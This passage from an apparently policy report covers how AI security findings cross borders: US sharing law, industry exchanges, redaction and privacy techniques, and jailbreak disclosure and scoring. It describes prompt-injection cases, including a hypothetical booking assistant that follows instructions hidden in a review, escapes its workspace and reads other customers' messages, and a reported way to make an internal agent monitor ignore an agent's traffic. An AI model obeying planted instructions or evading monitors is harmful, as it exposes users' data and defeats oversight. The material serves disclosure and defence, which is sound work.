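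The Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, was revived on 12 November and lapsed again for several days after the next deadline, in January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). The House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate's would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants new limits on government pressure over online speech in return for his support. The committee's leadership may change in 2027, which could end the deadlock. Companies have a reason to share information before the Act expires, because it will continue to protect whatever they lawfully shared by then.

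Whether it protects a finding about AI depends on the definitions. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information necessary to describe, among other things, a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. Security controls, in turn, are measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information. On a plain reading, this covers some findings and not others:

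| Finding | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's servers | Very probably | The report describes the weakness it used and the harm |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an AI assistant leak a user's files | Probably | The trick defeats a control that protects confidential information |
| A jailbreak gets a model to write malicious software | Arguable | The safeguard protects other people's systems, not the model's own |
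| A jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a toxin | Probably not | No information system is in danger |
| A model encourages a user to harm himself | No | No information system is in danger |

The definition of a cybersecurity threat also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so it may not cover a curious user who jailbreaks a chatbot.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that one could argue the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them to include distillation attacks, for example. His argument works for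 attacks on AI systems and break-ins by them, but it is hard to extend to a model's dangerous advice about biology.

The Act only partly covers sharing with foreign recipients. It protects sharing with a "private entity", which the U.S. Code defines as any person or private organisation, regardless of nationality, except a "foreign power". The Act therefore protects an American developer that warns a private French rival about a software flaw. A foreign power includes a foreign government and its parts, so the Act doesn't protect a warning sent to Britain's AI Security Institute. It doesn't forbid that warning, but the sender has to rely on other law. The Act also can't stop a lawsuit in Paris or override the GDPR.

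A company that sends an indicator to the American government electronically must normally use the Department of Homeland Security's process to keep its protection from lawsuits. There are exceptions for follow-up messages and for a company writing to its own regulator. A developer that emails an indicator to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, may therefore lose that protection.

The lapses offer a rough test of how much the Act matters. The Congressional Research Service warned that without it companies might share less and the market for some security services could collapse. Neither seems to have happened on a large scale. The Data Protection Report (2025) reported that sharing continued during the 2025 lapse, though companies had to reassess their legal risks. Daniel told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations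 from joining. A lapse of a few weeks, with renewal widely expected, is weak evidence of what permanent repeal would do. But it suggests that established partners share as much out of habit and self-interest as because of legal protection, and that newcomers, including most AI companies, may need more reassurance.

### Three exchanges for the industry

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among AI security measures and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Companies have one working exchange for such sharing, and two more have been proposed.

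The Frontier Model Forum runs the exchange that is now operating. The safety purposes its agreement permits include improving safeguards, designing tests and generating training data to close a known safety gap. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no numbers or examples. It wants to admit other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

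More than 120 organisations in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in August 2026. Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations and analyse the causes together, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). SAFE could then publish tests and guidance that anyone can reuse, and no single company would control SAFE's conclusions. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news. He adds that such behaviour often has no patch, so the usual channels for reporting software flaws suit it poorly.

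In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre under the Department of Homeland Security. Companies in the same industry use such centres to share warnings about threats, as banks, electricity companies and others have done for decades.

| Exchange | Who may join | What members exchange | Non-US members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Forum members, currently six | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | None outside American ownership |
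| SAFE (proposed) | Rules not settled; meant to represent the whole AI industry | Incidents, near misses and lessons from them | No nationality rule in the draft principles |
| AI sharing and analysis centre (planned) | Aimed at US critical infrastructure | Threats to AI security | Not addressed in the plan |

SAFE looks the most useful for a developer in Paris or Seoul, provided it attracts companies that have incidents to report. Its breadth could also be a weakness, because six companies that know each other can discuss a live jailbreak more freely than 120 can. A frontier developer may prefer to fix a problem first and then share only the lessons with SAFE. The American centre could admit foreign companies, since the equivalent body for banks has members in dozens of countries. But if it also passes on government intelligence, officials will probably want to know who receives it, and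 foreign members may get less than American ones.

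## Preparing a version that can cross the border

Legal restrictions on a file still apply after the sender joins an exchange. The sender usually has to prepare a second version that omits the details that cannot legally leave the country but keeps enough for the recipient to act on.

### Four steps

1. Split the finding into its parts (summary, severity, prompts, logs, code, scores) and keep each in its own file.
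2. Mark each part with the restriction that applies and the reason for it, such as "names of EU customers". A label like "sensitive" is too vague, because the next person can't tell what would lift the restriction.
3. Write down what the recipient is going to do with the finding and what it needs for that. A developer has to reproduce the failure, while a company that uses the model may only need to know which feature to switch off.
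4. Where the recipient needs a part that it may not have, remove the restricted detail, replace it with something harmless, or withhold the part and say so. Leave out anything the recipient doesn't need, even if the law would allow it.

The third step has to come before the fourth because someone who starts by deleting will keep going until nothing alarming is left, and by then the report may be useless. The first version can be short, since Gekker and colleagues advise putting speed and usefulness ahead of completeness.

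### What safety institutes should share

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (March 2025), Lara Thurnherr of King's College London proposed a rule for the British and American institutes, which see more information than others because the leading developers are in their countries. Each institute would by default share any information useful to the international network of institutes, unless it could include sensitive or proprietary material, or could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security if leaked. The institute would keep such information from the network, though it may still tell a trusted ally. It would decide unclear cases individually.

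| Tier | Examples | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an incident | Low risk; saves duplicated work and helps countries agree |
| "Gray Area": judge case by case | Preliminary research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, evaluation results once a model is public | Builds trust and consensus, but could guide attackers or upset the developer |
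| "High Trust": withhold from the network by default | Cyber incidents at developers, results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, model weights | A leak could help thieves and rivals, and developers might stop cooperating |

The first tier contains only standards, definitions, tools and advice, so an institute that followed the table literally would share no test results by default. Thurnherr's remarks suggest a way around this. She notes that the level of detail matters, that less detailed reports of cyber incidents might be shareable, and that later work should divide her categories further. Suppose an institute finds a jailbreak in an unreleased model that also works on models already in use. The result belongs in the top tier, but the institute could describe the jailbreak without mentioning the unreleased model.

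Canada's advice, written in 2026 for a series by members of the same network, starts from the opposite default. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the country's innovation department, recommends that evaluators "maximize transparency" and report at least five things:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform
- the method
- the exact model and settings
- the limits of the result, including statistical uncertainty
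- any conflict of interest

To illustrate uncertainty, ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scored 87 may be no better.

ISED would withhold dangerous test data, attack techniques that could help criminals, and part of any test set that developers might otherwise train on. How much to withhold depends on the audience. Developers may need full details of a vulnerability, trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under controls, and the public should get a description that doesn't help anyone misuse the model. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, while ISED says evaluators could send jailbreak methods securely to the developer or to members of the network.

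The Canadian approach is more useful to someone holding a single finding, because it allows several versions of that finding. But its list of things to withhold covers information that could enable misuse or spoil tests. It doesn't mention customers' names or export licences, so a sender who followed only that list could still break the law.

### Substitutes for raw data

| Substitute | Barrier it removes or lowers | What it leaves |
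|---|---|---|
| Redacted transcripts | Privacy law, if nobody remains identifiable | Localisation rules that cover anonymous data; export controls on dangerous answers |
| Synthetic transcripts | Privacy law and most localisation rules | Export controls and classification, if the method itself is restricted |
| Aggregate figures | Privacy law and most export controls | Trade secrets; classified scores |
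| Digital fingerprints | Much of the privacy risk | Doubt about whether they are personal data; no explanation of the failure |
| Remote access | Rules that require storage at home; fear of copying | Privacy and export law, if the visitor can see restricted material |
| A visit by the evaluator | British and EU export licences, in most cases | Privacy law, clearances and American deemed-export rules |

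#### Redacted and synthetic transcripts

The earlier redaction example counted only names and email addresses, but a job, a project and a span of years are often enough to identify someone. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews based on real people's public information and asked AI agents with web search to name the person behind each one. They then tested several defences on 143 of the interviews. A standard tool that masks names and places reduced the agents' average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one agent still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34.2%, but the false details could ruin a transcript as evidence.

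These figures overstate the risk to a typical user. The people had all written about themselves online, and at least one agent had already solved each of the 143 interviews. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews published by Anthropic, they found 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4%. But recovering redacted details takes little skill. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) did it with an AI agent, web search and a few ordinary prompts.

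This matters under the GDPR because an AI agent with a search engine is now a means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. A sender that relies on *EDPS v SRB* should try to re-identify people in its own redacted transcripts before sending them. It can run the model on its own machines, because two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's test used models that anyone can download. The search queries would still go to an outside service, so the sender needs to be careful about what they reveal.

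One way to redact well is to decide what to keep before looking for what to cut. The prompts in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) first have a model identify the main topic of an interview and the details to preserve or generalise. Another prompt has it find phrases that a stranger could search for. The sender of an AI failure report would keep the exact wording that caused the failure and change "the midwife on Fair Isle" to "a health worker in a remote place".

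Senders also need to test their redaction tools on files that contain sensitive data. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, withdrew a perfect score for removing secrets from logs because the test files had contained no secrets. Planting a few fake passwords and customer names in the files would have exposed the mistake.

A synthetic transcript is a new conversation that causes the same failure. The sender writes it, runs it on the model to confirm that the failure occurs, and sends it in place of the original. The sender should invent the user entirely. Wen and Li's interviews were also synthetic, but the best agents identified almost half of the people behind them because the facts came from real lives. The sender should also label the transcript as synthetic, since it shows that the failure can happen but not how often real users encounter it.

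#### Counts and statistical noise

A table of incidents by type and month contains no conversations, but a small count can reveal something about a person, especially to a reader who knows most of the other people counted. *Differential privacy* adds a random number to each count so that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular person is included.

The random number often comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. With noise of scale *b*, the chance that the error exceeds *t* is e^(−t/b). At scale 1, this chance is 5% when *t* is ln 20, or about 3, so the reported count is within about 3 of the true count 95% of the time.

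| True count | Likely reported range | Use to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 397 to 403 | Good: the error is under 1% |
| 20 | 17 to 23 | Fair: enough to see a large change |
| 2 | −1 to 5 | None |

If the true count is 2, the rounded figure has about an 11% chance of being zero or less, and the recipient may then conclude that nothing happened. A scale of 1 is also enough only if each person appears in just one incident. If one user could appear in five, the same protection requires a scale of 5, and the likely error grows to 15.

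Pooling helps a little, because a body that all the institutes trust can add noise once to the total, which causes less error than each institute adding its own noise first. If ten institutes have two incidents each, adding noise separately gives the total of 20 a likely error of about 9. But the most serious AI incidents are rare, and a recipient learns more from a short description of each, without personal details, than from any count.

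#### Digital fingerprints

Antivirus companies have long exchanged short codes that identify a malicious file without sending the file. Ordinary codes fail for jailbreaks because changing one word of the prompt changes the whole code. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a fingerprint developed at Microsoft that still matches when an attacker rewords the prompt.

The software first replaces names and account numbers with placeholders. It then turns the text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embeddings aren't safe to share, because researchers have reconstructed the original text from them, so the software keeps only the sign of each number, as a 1 or a 0, and flips some of these bits at random. It leaves each bit unchanged with probability e^α/(e^α + 1), where a lower α means more privacy and worse matching. At α = 2, about 88% of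 the bits stay the same.

The recipient fingerprints its own logs the same way and looks for close matches. On a measure that combines missed and false matches, where 1 is perfect, BinaryShield scored 0.94 and an older privacy-preserving method scored 0.77. In a test meant to resemble a large company's traffic, BinaryShield's accuracy was 79.2%.

Flipping bits protects each single bit better than it protects the whole prompt, because a fingerprint contains many bits about the same text. A recipient can also guess a prompt, fingerprint the guess and see whether it matches. Gill and colleagues designed the system for separate services within one organisation, so two countries would first have to agree to use the same software and settings. Even then, a recipient can only use a fingerprint to check whether it has seen a similar attack, so the fingerprint would be useless to a safety institute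 with no user logs.

#### Remote access

A sender can leave the file on its own server and let a foreign evaluator log in. This prevents bulk copying, though not photographs of the screen, and it satisfies laws that only require a copy to stay in the country. Privacy law still applies. Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, says in *Are we making a restricted transfer?* that a transfer takes place when a separate organisation abroad opens personal data on a British server, and that the sender must have a legal route ready before it grants access. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023), even giving someone the password to a file can count as making the data available, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra.

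Export law works in much the same way. According to the UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, someone in Britain needs a licence before a person abroad opens controlled technology on a server or sees it on a shared screen. Neither encryption nor the server's location changes this requirement.

Remote queries avoid more of these problems, because the evaluator never sees the data. The non-profit OpenMined makes software for this purpose called PySyft. The UK government's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* explains that a researcher sends a question to the server and gets back only the answer. A question such as "how many of these conversations mention medication?" returns a number. Somebody still has to check the answers before they leave the server, since a narrow enough question can single out one person, and an answer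 could contain controlled technical information.

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer chip that hides data even from the machine's owner. It suits cases where the developer can't reveal its model and the tester can't reveal its questions. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial with a biology dataset held by Britain's AI Security Institute and an open-source model that Anthropic supplied as a stand-in for its own. CAISI has since agreed to work with OpenMined on similar methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Enclaves are promising for planned evaluations, but a written summary is quicker for an urgent warning.

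#### Inviting the evaluator in

British export rules generally require no licence for sharing controlled technology within Britain, whatever the recipient's nationality. The main exception is technology meant for weapons of mass destruction abroad. A British team can therefore show a Japanese official its exploit code in London, though a licence may be needed if she flies home with a copy on her laptop. An American team gains much less from a visit, because showing her controlled technology in Seattle counts as an export to Japan, known as a deemed export.

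Privacy law can produce the opposite result. The ICO looks at where the receiving organisation is based rather than where the data are. If the official reads customers' messages in London on behalf of her institute, that may still count as a transfer to Japan. The team can solve both problems by removing the messages and showing her the code in person.

Visitors can also find things that no file would have shown them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing its system for monitoring internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitor ignored it, and called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's systems.

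Visitors may also overhear secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest having visitors use company-owned devices, screening notes before they leave the building, and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Few institutes can spare staff for many such visits, so visits make most sense for serious findings that a written version can't convey.

### One finding, three versions

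Suppose a travel company in Leeds sells a booking assistant built on an imaginary American model, Kestrel 5. The company's red team hides instructions in a hotel review. When the assistant reads the review, it writes and runs a program that breaks out of its *workspace* (the isolated area where the developer lets it run code) and opens other customers' messages. The team had carelessly tested on a copy of the live system, so its file on the test contains the exploit code and 40 real messages from three customers in France and Germany.

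The team wants to tell the developer, Japan's safety institute and eventually the public. It marks up the file like this:

| Part | Restriction | Developer | Japanese institute | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' messages | British and EU privacy law | Replace with invented ones | Give the number of customers | Give the number of customers |
| Hidden instructions | None in law, but useful to attackers | Send | Replace with a harmless test | Describe |
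| Exploit program | Export controls to check; useful to attackers | Send after checking | Withhold | Withhold |
| Notes on building similar programs | Export controls | Send what the repair requires | Withhold | Withhold |
| Log of the assistant's actions | Customers' names | Replace the names | Summarise | Leave out |
| Success rate | None | Send | Send | Send |

Britain belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the Arrangement's exclusion for vulnerability disclosure should cover the notes the developer needs for the repair. The team couldn't rely on a plan to publish, as an American researcher sometimes can, because British guidance treats information as public only once it is freely available. Sending a controlled draft to a reviewer abroad may need a licence.

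The developer gets this version through an encrypted channel:

> Kestrel 5 (version of 2 November, default settings) obeys instructions hidden in a web page. In 60 of 500 attempts it wrote and ran a program that left the workspace and read other customers' messages. We attach the hidden text, the program, the log, and the request numbers from our test account. We have replaced the real messages with invented ones and repeated the attack to confirm that it still works.

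The institute gets this one:

> Kestrel 5 (version of 2 November, default settings) can obey instructions hidden in a web page, leave its workspace and read other customers' messages. It did so in 60 of 500 attempts (12%; 95% confidence interval 9% to 15%). We rate this as severe because an attacker only has to post a review. Our test exposed three customers' messages to our own staff, but we know of no real attack. The attached page contains an instruction to create an empty file outside the assistant's workspace. Any model that tries to follow it may share the flaw. The developer has the program that completes the escape, but we have withheld it from this report. Britain's AI Security Institute has run the program and agrees with our rating. Until there is a fix, operators should stop the assistant from running programs after it has read an outside web page.

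The public version comes out after the repair:

> In 12% of 500 attempts, our booking assistant, built on Kestrel 5, followed instructions hidden in a web page and read other customers' messages. Our test exposed three customers' messages to our own staff, and we have told those customers. The developer released a fix on 1 December, and businesses using an older version should update. We have withheld the hidden text and the program because they would help attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute has examined both and agrees that the flaw was severe. We are a paying customer of the developer.

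The British institute's statement makes up for some of what the other readers can't see. The idea comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. It recommends that a developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a safety institute, and print that body's statement in the public report. Here the exploit program can reach the British institute without crossing a border.

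The team adds no noise to the number of customers involved. If the company has 40,000 customers, saying that three were involved identifies nobody by itself, while noise of scale 1 could change the three to anything from zero to six.

### Signs of over-redaction

A version has lost too much detail if the recipient can't use it to do its job. A developer usually needs enough detail to reproduce the failure, while other recipients may need enough to judge its severity. Suppose the team had told the Japanese institute only that "a widely used model has a weakness in handling outside content". The institute wouldn't know which model to test, whether the attack works once in 500 attempts or every time, or whether the result is a rude reply or a stolen file.

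The attack's success rate is easy to leave out of the report. The attack works on Kestrel 5 in 12% of attempts, so a developer that tries it ten times has a 28% chance of seeing it fail every time and, without the rate, might dismiss the report. If the developer knows the rate and the attack fails 40 times in a row, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, it can conclude that its setup differs from the team's and ask what is missing.

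Before sending the new version, the sender can check for this by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the original file to use it for the recipient's task. With the developer's version, the colleague tries to make the model fail. With the institute's version, the colleague rates the severity and decides whom to warn. If the rating is far from the sender's own, the sender has cut something that mattered. A reader of the public version shouldn't be able to repeat the attack, but should still reach roughly the same rating.

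The sender should also mark each omission. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) advises developers to explain any omissions, because a report with clearly described redactions is more useful to regulators and reviewers. Like METR, the sender can also say whether its conclusions depend on the missing material. A foreign institute that reads "we removed the program, and our severity rating depends on it" would know to ask for a visit before relying on the rating.

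## Reporting a flaw through vulnerability disclosure

A redacted report still needs a recipient who will act on it. For ordinary software, the industry has spent more than three decades developing a procedure for this, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed date. Finders and makers are routinely in different countries. The procedure works less well for AI, partly because many AI flaws affect several developers at once and have no lasting fix.

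### From private report to publication

The case of Log4Shell shows the usual steps in disclosing a vulnerability and some of the ways they fail. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that programs all over the world use to keep logs.

1. The finder reports the flaw privately. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, in China, wrote to the Apache Software Foundation, the American charity that maintains Log4j.
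2. The maker confirms that the flaw is real. Apache's volunteers did so and began work on a repair.
3. The flaw gets an identifier, in this case CVE-2021-44228.
4. The maker prepares a fix while the finder keeps quiet.
5. The maker publishes the fix with an advisory, and the finder may then publish the details.

The secrecy ended on 9 December, when someone posted a working attack online. Almost nobody had installed the fix by then. The first fix was also incomplete, so users had to update again within days.

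The identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw a number so that organizations in different countries can tell they are discussing the same one. The American non-profit MITRE runs the list with US government money, under a contract that came within hours of expiring in April 2025. Companies and agencies in many countries may also issue numbers for the products they cover.

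The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which published the two widespread jailbreaks of 2025, helps when a finder can't reach the maker or when several makers share a flaw. It normally publishes 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, even if no fix exists, which prevents the maker from suppressing the report. That is a long wait, because attackers now need less than a day on average to exploit a flaw, according to figures Swire cites.

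The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 sets out how a maker should receive reports, keep the finder informed and write advisories. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how to investigate and repair the flaw. Both are voluntary and neither overrides national law, but they give a finder and a maker in different countries the same expectations. Export law also allows for the procedure through the Wassenaar exclusions.

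All of this assumes that very few people know about a flaw before it is fixed. China and the EU have both passed laws that involve the state before then.

### China's two-day rule

China's regulations on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A maker that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not it has a fix. The regulations also forbid finders from sharing details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

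A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in an American model is therefore allowed to report it to the developer, but probably not to CERT/CC or a foreign safety institute. If the same flaw affects a second American model, she may tell that model's developer about its own product. The regulations were written for security flaws in hardware and software, without chatbots in mind, so it is unclear whether they cover jailbreaks.

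The Log4Shell flaw tested the regulations within three months. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. Alibaba had told Apache, which is normal international practice. The regulations require makers to report flaws but only encourage other finders to do so, so the suspension suggests that official pressure goes beyond what the regulations require.

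Two studies connect the regulations to Chinese state hacking. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) found that China-based attackers had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year and judged that the increase probably reflected the new reporting duty. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports it receives with China's national computer emergency team. The team's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency.

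Cary and Del Rosso therefore showed that spies could see the reports, and Microsoft showed that attacks increased around the time the law took effect. Neither traced a particular flaw from a mandatory report to an attack, and Chinese hackers might have found more flaws even without the new law. There is also little sign that researchers in China stopped helping foreign companies, since they still feature prominently in Microsoft's annual lists of its most valuable outside reporters.

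### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single platform.

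| | China's regulations | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The maker learns of a flaw | The maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours |
| Recipient | A ministry | A national cybersecurity team and ENISA |
| Telling foreigners | Before publication, only the product's maker | No special restriction |

In October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating, about fifty security experts warned in an open letter that the Act would give dozens of government bodies details of unpatched flaws. They feared that some governments would use the details for spying, that hackers would steal them, and that researchers would report less. The final text addresses some of these concerns. The national team that receives a report may delay passing it on for security reasons, and in exceptional cases ENISA at first gets only general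 information. The danger is also limited because a flaw must be reported only once it is under attack, when at least one attacker already knows about it. But a leak could still do a lot of damage by revealing the flaw to hundreds of other criminal groups.

In early December 2026, the duty was less than three months old, too new to show whether the experts were right. Even a first year with no known leaks would be weak evidence, because a spy who read the reports would try to avoid detection.

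Many AI findings fall outside the Act. It covers products with digital elements, including the remote computing they depend on, so it probably covers a chatbot's phone app but not a chatbot available only through a website. A researcher's good-faith test doesn't count as exploitation. If criminals use hidden instructions to make an assistant leak a customer's files, the developer may well have to report it. It is much less clear that someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from his own account to write phishing emails has exploited a vulnerability in the Act's sense.

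### Why AI flaws fit badly

A software flaw usually has one maker, a list of affected versions and a repair that removes it. AI flaws often lack all three.

Jailbreaks may have no clean fix. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products instead of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) counter in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both positions are compatible with Vassilev's proof, which doesn't rule out blocking a particular technique.

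Anthropic's filter against the technique in the Amazon report still misses up to 1% of attempts. If exactly 1% got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That figure overstates the danger, because Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it has other safeguards too. Because a fix can be partial, a finder and a developer who agree to publish "after the fix" should decide in advance what success rate counts as fixed.

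AI flaws may also appear only some of the time. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *FLARE-AI* that users often can't see which version of a hosted model they are using, and may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the developer changes the model. A finder should therefore record the date, the settings and how often the flaw appeared before reporting it.

A third difficulty is that a jailbreak for one developer's model can also work on another's. Research by a co-author of *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* used simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. A developer that announces a fix may therefore show attackers what to try on its rivals' models. CERT/CC can help several developers publish their fixes together.

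Finally, many AI failures are harms rather than security bugs. When a chatbot encourages self-harm, there is no attacker and no software boundary has failed. The CVE list is better suited to security bugs. In 2025, Microsoft assigned a CVE number to EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden instructions in an email make its Copilot assistant leak company data. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE entries for machine learning, which must reflect a narrow definition. No comparable list exists for harmful advice.

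### Where a finder can report a jailbreak now

Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. In August 2026 they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or had no programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

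Reporting routes differ in what they allow the finder to disclose. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 to Anthropic without signing a confidentiality agreement. The finder may tell other affected developers and may publish once the timing is agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI accept reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only from approved participants who sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

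These agreements could block the most important cross-border warnings. A German researcher who submits a weapons jailbreak under such an agreement may have no clear right to tell the safety institute in London or a French developer whose model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want exceptions that let researchers tell governments and affected developers, and a researcher should ask for these before signing. Both would benefit from better terms for people like themselves, and the unanswered email is a single case, but their account of the agreements rests on the companies' published rules.

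It is reasonable to keep weapons-related prompts and the model's answers secret, because a leaked prompt could help someone kill people before any developer reacts. But this risk doesn't justify hiding the fact that the model had a serious flaw long after it has been fixed.

### FLARE-AI and the proposals behind it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three measures for handling outside reports of flaws: a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaw and protect those who report them, and a shared centre that passes reports to every affected developer. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026, implements the first measure and part of the third.

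Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. These required between 4 and about 20 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, partly because of local laws, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two forms asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public, information that recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

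FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool rejects the report and shows which authorities to contact, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. The finder must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30.

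The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the affected model. The finder can download the report and send it herself, or have the tool send it to recipients she chooses from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Each recipient has a copy, but by default FLARE-AI keeps none on its servers, so it avoids creating the central store of unpatched flaws that worried critics of the Cyber Resilience Act.

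Sending a report to many recipients at once is convenient but legally risky. None of the three screening questions concerns personal data, export controls or the finder's own country. A researcher in China who selected every suggested recipient could break the country's ban on disclosing flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. A European who attached a user's conversation could make several data transfers under the GDPR. Leaving transcripts out of the first report avoids the GDPR problem.

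Between June and August 2025, 49 experts from 32 organisations commented on the design. Some were security researchers who used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They found ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, which the designers corrected. This shows that people can complete the form, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Most of the experts were from North America and Europe. The tool also doesn't prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, so using it won't by itself satisfy a legal reporting duty.

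### Scoring a jailbreak

When a report reaches several countries, the recipients need to agree on how serious it is. Software companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic outlined an equivalent for jailbreaks that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published a fuller draft days later.

The draft's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times worse than the one below. A reviewer scores four criteria and adds up the points.

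Suppose a researcher in Nairobi spends two months developing a prompt that gets the imaginary model Kestrel 5 to write working attacks on one brand of database. An expert would need a week to write each attack, and no widely available model can write them. The prompt works on the first try, and she has told only the developer.

| Criterion | What it measures | This jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
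| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Saves experts a week per attack | High |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | Several flaws, but only one product | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs once he has the technique | Works on the first try | High |
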